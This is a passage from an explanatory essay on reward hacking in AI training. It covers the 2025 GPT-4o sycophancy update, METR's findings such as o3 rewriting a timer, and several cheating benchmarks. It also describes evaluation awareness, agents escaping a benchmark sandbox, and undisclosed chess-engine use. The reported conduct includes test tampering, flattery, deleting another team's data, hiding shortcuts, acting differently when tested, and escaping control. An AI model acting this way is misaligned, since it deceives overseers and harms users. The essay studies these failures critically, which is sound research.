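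A standard simplified model of reinforcement learning, which is not Apollo's own decomposition, shows what such a pressure can look like. Suppose a model shows a trait in a share p of its answers, and these answers earn g more reward on average than the others. If a training step multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(ηr), where r is its reward and η is a small number that sets the strength of the step, then

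change in p ≈ η × p × (1 − p) × g

If p is 10%, g is 0.2 and η is 0.5, one step raises p to about 10.9%. If p is only 0.1%, the same step raises it to about 0.11%. A rare trait therefore spreads slowly at first, even with the same g, and developers might overlook it for most of a training run.

The formula depends on the reward associated with a trait, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. If models that think about their grader earn slightly more reward on many kinds of task, this habit will spread. If thinking about the grader makes no difference to the reward, or wastes effort the task needs, the habit will stay rare or disappear. That could be why two training runs with similar methods have different effects on reward-seeking.

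The simplified model treats each answer separately, so it leaves out the main finding of the trait experiments, which is that training on medical conversations changed how a model behaved on programming tasks. This happened because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. A useful theory has to account for this carry-over as well as for direct selection. Apollo Research has made a start by testing its framework on several training set-ups and models, but predicting how a trait will behave where no reward exists is harder.

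### Whether values carry over as well as skills

Some researchers doubt that good values will ever carry over as reliably as skills do. They argue mainly that skills help with almost any task. A model that reasons well will do better at mathematics, programming and predicting text, so almost every loss function favours good reasoning. Even a badly designed task usually teaches some skill. For example, a model trained on a programming test that contains an error may get better at finding errors in tests.

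Good values have no such general advantage. A model that always tells the truth will earn less reward than one that flatters whenever the grader prefers flattery. Small faults in the reward can therefore push training away from the intended values while doing little harm to skills. In the formula above, g is positive for good reasoning almost everywhere, but for honesty only where graders can recognise and reward it.

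The second part of the argument is that a capable system can often correct its factual mistakes but may not correct flaws in its values. If it has learned a wrong rule for estimating how much weight a beam can carry, its designs will fail, and it can trace the failure back to the rule. But if it has learned to value approval slightly more than honesty, nothing in the outside world will show it that this is a mistake. It might notice the preference and see no reason to change it, because it would judge the preference by the values it already has.

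This is a good reason to expect a difference, but it doesn't establish how large the difference is. Training on health conversations did improve honesty about code, which would be surprising if values carried over only to nearly identical situations. A model could also value doing what its developers intend, which would give it a reason to correct its other values, but developers would first have to instil that value accurately.

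*Broadening the training set for alignment* offers a more practical response, although it does not address this argument. It compares learning values to learning the concept of a fork. A network trained only on forks with three to five prongs may not recognise one with two. Training it on many kinds of fork, in different materials and from different angles, makes it more likely to learn what they have in common. Similarly, a model trained only to be helpful in short conversations may not have learned how to act when it has a chance to escape human control.

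The essay therefore recommends varying both the decisions the model faces in training and the surrounding details. For example, a user might argue convincingly that the model should copy itself to another computer to prevent a disaster, or the model might realise that it could influence people to run the world better. Details such as the length and setting of the conversation would vary so that the model learns which of them don't matter. Even a small share of such examples might help, which fits OpenAI's success with 5%.

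According to the essay, if most of the training rewards a model for ruthlessly pursuing its tasks, a few lessons in which it concludes that it would never seek power may not last. A model that reasons well could notice the conflict and decide that the lessons were wrong. Broader training could then give developers false confidence, because the model would give the right answers to questions about its goals until it had thought about them long enough.

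Broader training also does little to reduce reward-seeking. It helps a model that has learned too narrow a version of a trait, because each new kind of situation shows where that version fails. But each situation needs a grader, and a model that has learned to please graders can do well in all of them. Developers who broaden their training therefore still need a test that distinguishes a model with the intended trait from one that seeks reward, such as comparing copies with opposite beliefs, and they need to keep that test out of training.

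## Observations of released systems

Rudner and Toner's example of reward hacking, a boat that went in circles and never finished its race, comes from a 2016 OpenAI experiment. Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a video game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), they assumed that the score would still reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, timing its laps to hit the same three targets just after they reappeared, and scored 20% higher on average than human players.

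The researchers had not set out to demonstrate anything with this game. They could diagnose the problem easily because they knew exactly how the game awarded points and could watch the agent play.

Unlike most experiments, observations of released systems cover models trained at full scale, on rewards chosen to make a good product, and used by real people who ask for things that no tester planned. But these systems are harder to study because there is usually nothing to compare them with, such as a second version of the model that differs in only one respect. Companies also seldom publish their reward signals, so outsiders who see a model cheat often can't tell whether training rewarded it for cheating.

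Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. The complaints come from ordinary work, but nobody has verified them, and nobody knows how many sessions went well, so they can't be used to estimate how often these problems occur. They also leave out cases where the user didn't notice that the agent had faked a result.

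### User approval as a reward

OpenAI has given an unusually detailed account of one failure in a released system. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. The next day it began to restore the previous version.

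OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

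An invented example shows how a modest change in the weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 6 points and a flattering one 5, while user feedback gives them 5 and 8. If feedback has a weight of 10%, the honest answer wins by 5.9 to 5.3. At 30%, the flattering answer wins by 5.9 to 5.7, so training now pushes the model toward flattery even though neither signal has changed.

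Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged the model in this trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also one of the new training signals. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both the training and the trial, so the trial was a poor check on that part of the training.

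OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good quantitative results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only measure that did not depend on user approval or prewritten questions.

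Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with deception or personality, even when the metrics look good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy, since some people tire of flattery or suffer from bad advice. But it is still a proxy, because a user can stay satisfied for years with an assistant that never disagrees.

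The episode resembles the overoptimisation seen in the experiments with gold models, but OpenAI's update was not measured for a similar curve. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment. Without a version that left out only the new feedback signal, nobody can say how much of the flattery that signal caused.

### Passing tests and writing usable software

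Developers want software that works in use and that other programmers can maintain. Tests are a proxy for this goal, and programming looks like a better case for training on a proxy because a computer can run them. But a model can pass the tests without meeting the goal, either by cheating or by writing poor code.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, describes many cases of cheating. In one, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster, and o3 rewrote the timer so that it always showed a fast result. o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on a set of difficult research engineering tasks, but in only 0.7% of runs on a larger and more varied set of software tasks. METR attributes part of the difference to o3 being able to see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. When METR described one of the hacks to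 o3 and asked whether it fitted the user's intentions, o3 answered no all ten times.

Code written without gaming the tests can also pass them and still not be ready to use. In August 2025, METR reported giving 18 real tasks from open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to be merged into the projects. METR estimated that the code that passed would need another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average to fix problems such as missing documentation, thin test coverage and untidy code.

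In March 2026, METR published a comparison based on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. METR asked maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review solutions by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. This figure allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of human-written solutions that the projects had merged. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the agents, because a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainer and a chance to revise.

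Tests can also reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests with this flaw. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description didn't mention. The 59% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose difficult problems, but the faulty ones it found make up at least 16% of the total.

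According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training and concluded that the benchmark had lost its value. A model that remembers the original solution can pass by supplying the unmentioned name, while one that solves the problem afresh fails. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory more than better programming.

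Some newer benchmarks try to measure whether code is worth merging. *FrontierCode 2.0*, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%, in Anthropic's comparison the following month. A maintainer's approval is much closer to what developers want than passing a set of tests. But maintainers can't review every answer in a training run, so a developer who wanted to train on this criterion would again need a reward model or a rubric.

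### How often current models cheat

On 6 December 2026, TechRadar reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks (Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). The report appears to be about a study that the AI safety company Gray Swan had released five days earlier. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

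| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be due to chance. Those among the best models are less certain, as the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average can also hide a serious weakness, since a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%.

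Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report this. The agent may have been careless rather than trying to fool anyone, but the harm to the other team would be the same.

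Gray Swan pays for these tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so others can examine the results.

Kolter hopes the rankings will start a "race to the top" in safety, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. If companies compete on the rankings, the benchmark becomes a target. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the benchmark a held-out proxy. Developers could still train on similar scenarios of their own, which might improve their scores more than their models' behaviour elsewhere.

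Other tests give very different rates, even for the same models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30% on HoneyBench, a benchmark still in development. The two models had the same score in Gray Swan's test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports rates between 0% and 13.9% for 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check or working out the answer from nearby data. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (MIRI, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks, for example by trying to steal the grading rubric from the testing software.

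The rate therefore depends on the tasks as much as on the model. A benchmark with more loopholes will produce a higher rate. None of these figures measures how often a model cheats in ordinary use.

Cybersecurity tasks offer many loopholes because the skills they require also help an agent break into the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on such tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. In a larger study, Kouremetis (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026) gave 22 models 23 tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. When the prompt gave no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. Their other passes came from searching the internet for published solutions, reading the answer from the testing system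 or taking similar shortcuts.

Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately and, in the strictest version, listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the testing system. Four models cheated more after a warning, but this could be chance, since there were only 23 runs per model and prompt. The amount of cheating found also depended heavily on the audit. Kouremetis notes that NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

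Cheating also depends on what an agent sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments in which agents shared a record of their submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The experiments, which used six leading models and more than 20,000 agents, suggest that tests of a single agent can understate how much the same model would cheat as part of a team.

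A low rate is also hard to interpret if the model can recognise a test. In one of peralice's scenarios, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. In some runs, Fable 5.2 also described its solution falsely, and peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly flagged the run as cheating. A grader that relied on the model's description would have missed these cases. peralice calls the results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work.

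*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity indicated that in 43% of test conversations the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema notes, the report gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Reward-seeking could also lower cheating rates in tests if training has taught a model what the graders penalise.

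The newest models probably cheat less in some respects. Opus 5.5 scored well below Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test, and Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the added line. It is much less certain how far this extends to situations that don't look like tests. Cheating on a test can also do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

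### Chess and the meaning of "your ability"

All these rates depend on someone deciding what counts as cheating. This is easy when a model tampers with a game instead of playing it, even if the instructions leave room for interpretation. In 2025, Palisade Research told models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program they could not beat. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, recounts that o3 never won fairly but hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces.

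A November 2026 test is harder to judge. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated another researcher's experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The prompt said the test would measure "your ability to play chess" against the best chess programs and that only a win would score. It did not mention using other programs to choose moves. Astra used the Stockfish engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final output.

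Hoang then added a short definition of the model's own ability as what it could work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Astra read the definition at the start of each of five games, never used the engine, and lost all five. Hoang next tried 41 other prompts, three times each, and ran ten new games with each of the five most promising.

| Wording of the prompt | Games in which Astra used the engine |
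|---|---|
| "Your ability", without a definition | 20 of 20 |
| "Your own ability", with the full definition | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning" in place of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

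The number of games is small, but the change is far too large to be due to chance. Five games are too few, however, to establish that the rate fell to zero. If Astra still used the engine in 45% of games with the full definition, it would play five games without the engine about one time in twenty.

Hoang argues that the original prompt was ambiguous. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, so the model could reasonably count the tools in its environment as part of its ability. The shorter wordings support this view, since they almost eliminated use of the engine without forbidding it. The scoring rules stayed the same, and a loss was worth nothing. A model optimizing only for the stated score would therefore have gone on using the engine, but Astra accepted losing once the instruction was clear.

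There are also reasons to see the original behaviour as misconduct. Hoang concedes that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should choose its own moves. Most people taking such a test would know this without a definition. Astra's failure to disclose the engine is harder to excuse than its decision to use it. If Astra took the engine to be allowed, it may have seen no need to mention it, but anyone who read only the result would have been misled about how well Astra plays chess. The definition might also have worked partly by revealing what was being tested, in which case Astra's restraint would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

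Hoang wants evaluators to distinguish failing to infer an unstated rule from knowingly breaking a rule. They could adapt METR's question to o3 by showing Astra the original prompt in a separate session and asking whether an engine was allowed. If Astra said no, misunderstanding would be a poor explanation for the 20 games. If it said yes, the problem would lie mostly in the prompt. On the present evidence, the unclear instruction explains much of the engine use but does not excuse Astra's failure to disclose it.

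Developers can fix a misunderstanding with clearer instructions, but a model that knowingly breaks rules may look for another way around them, as some models did in Kouremetis's study. Unclear instructions are a problem for the user either way. Brendan Long, commenting on Hoang's post, points out that Hoang could try many wordings and see which one worked, but someone who relies on a model for real work has to know in advance that it will do what they meant.
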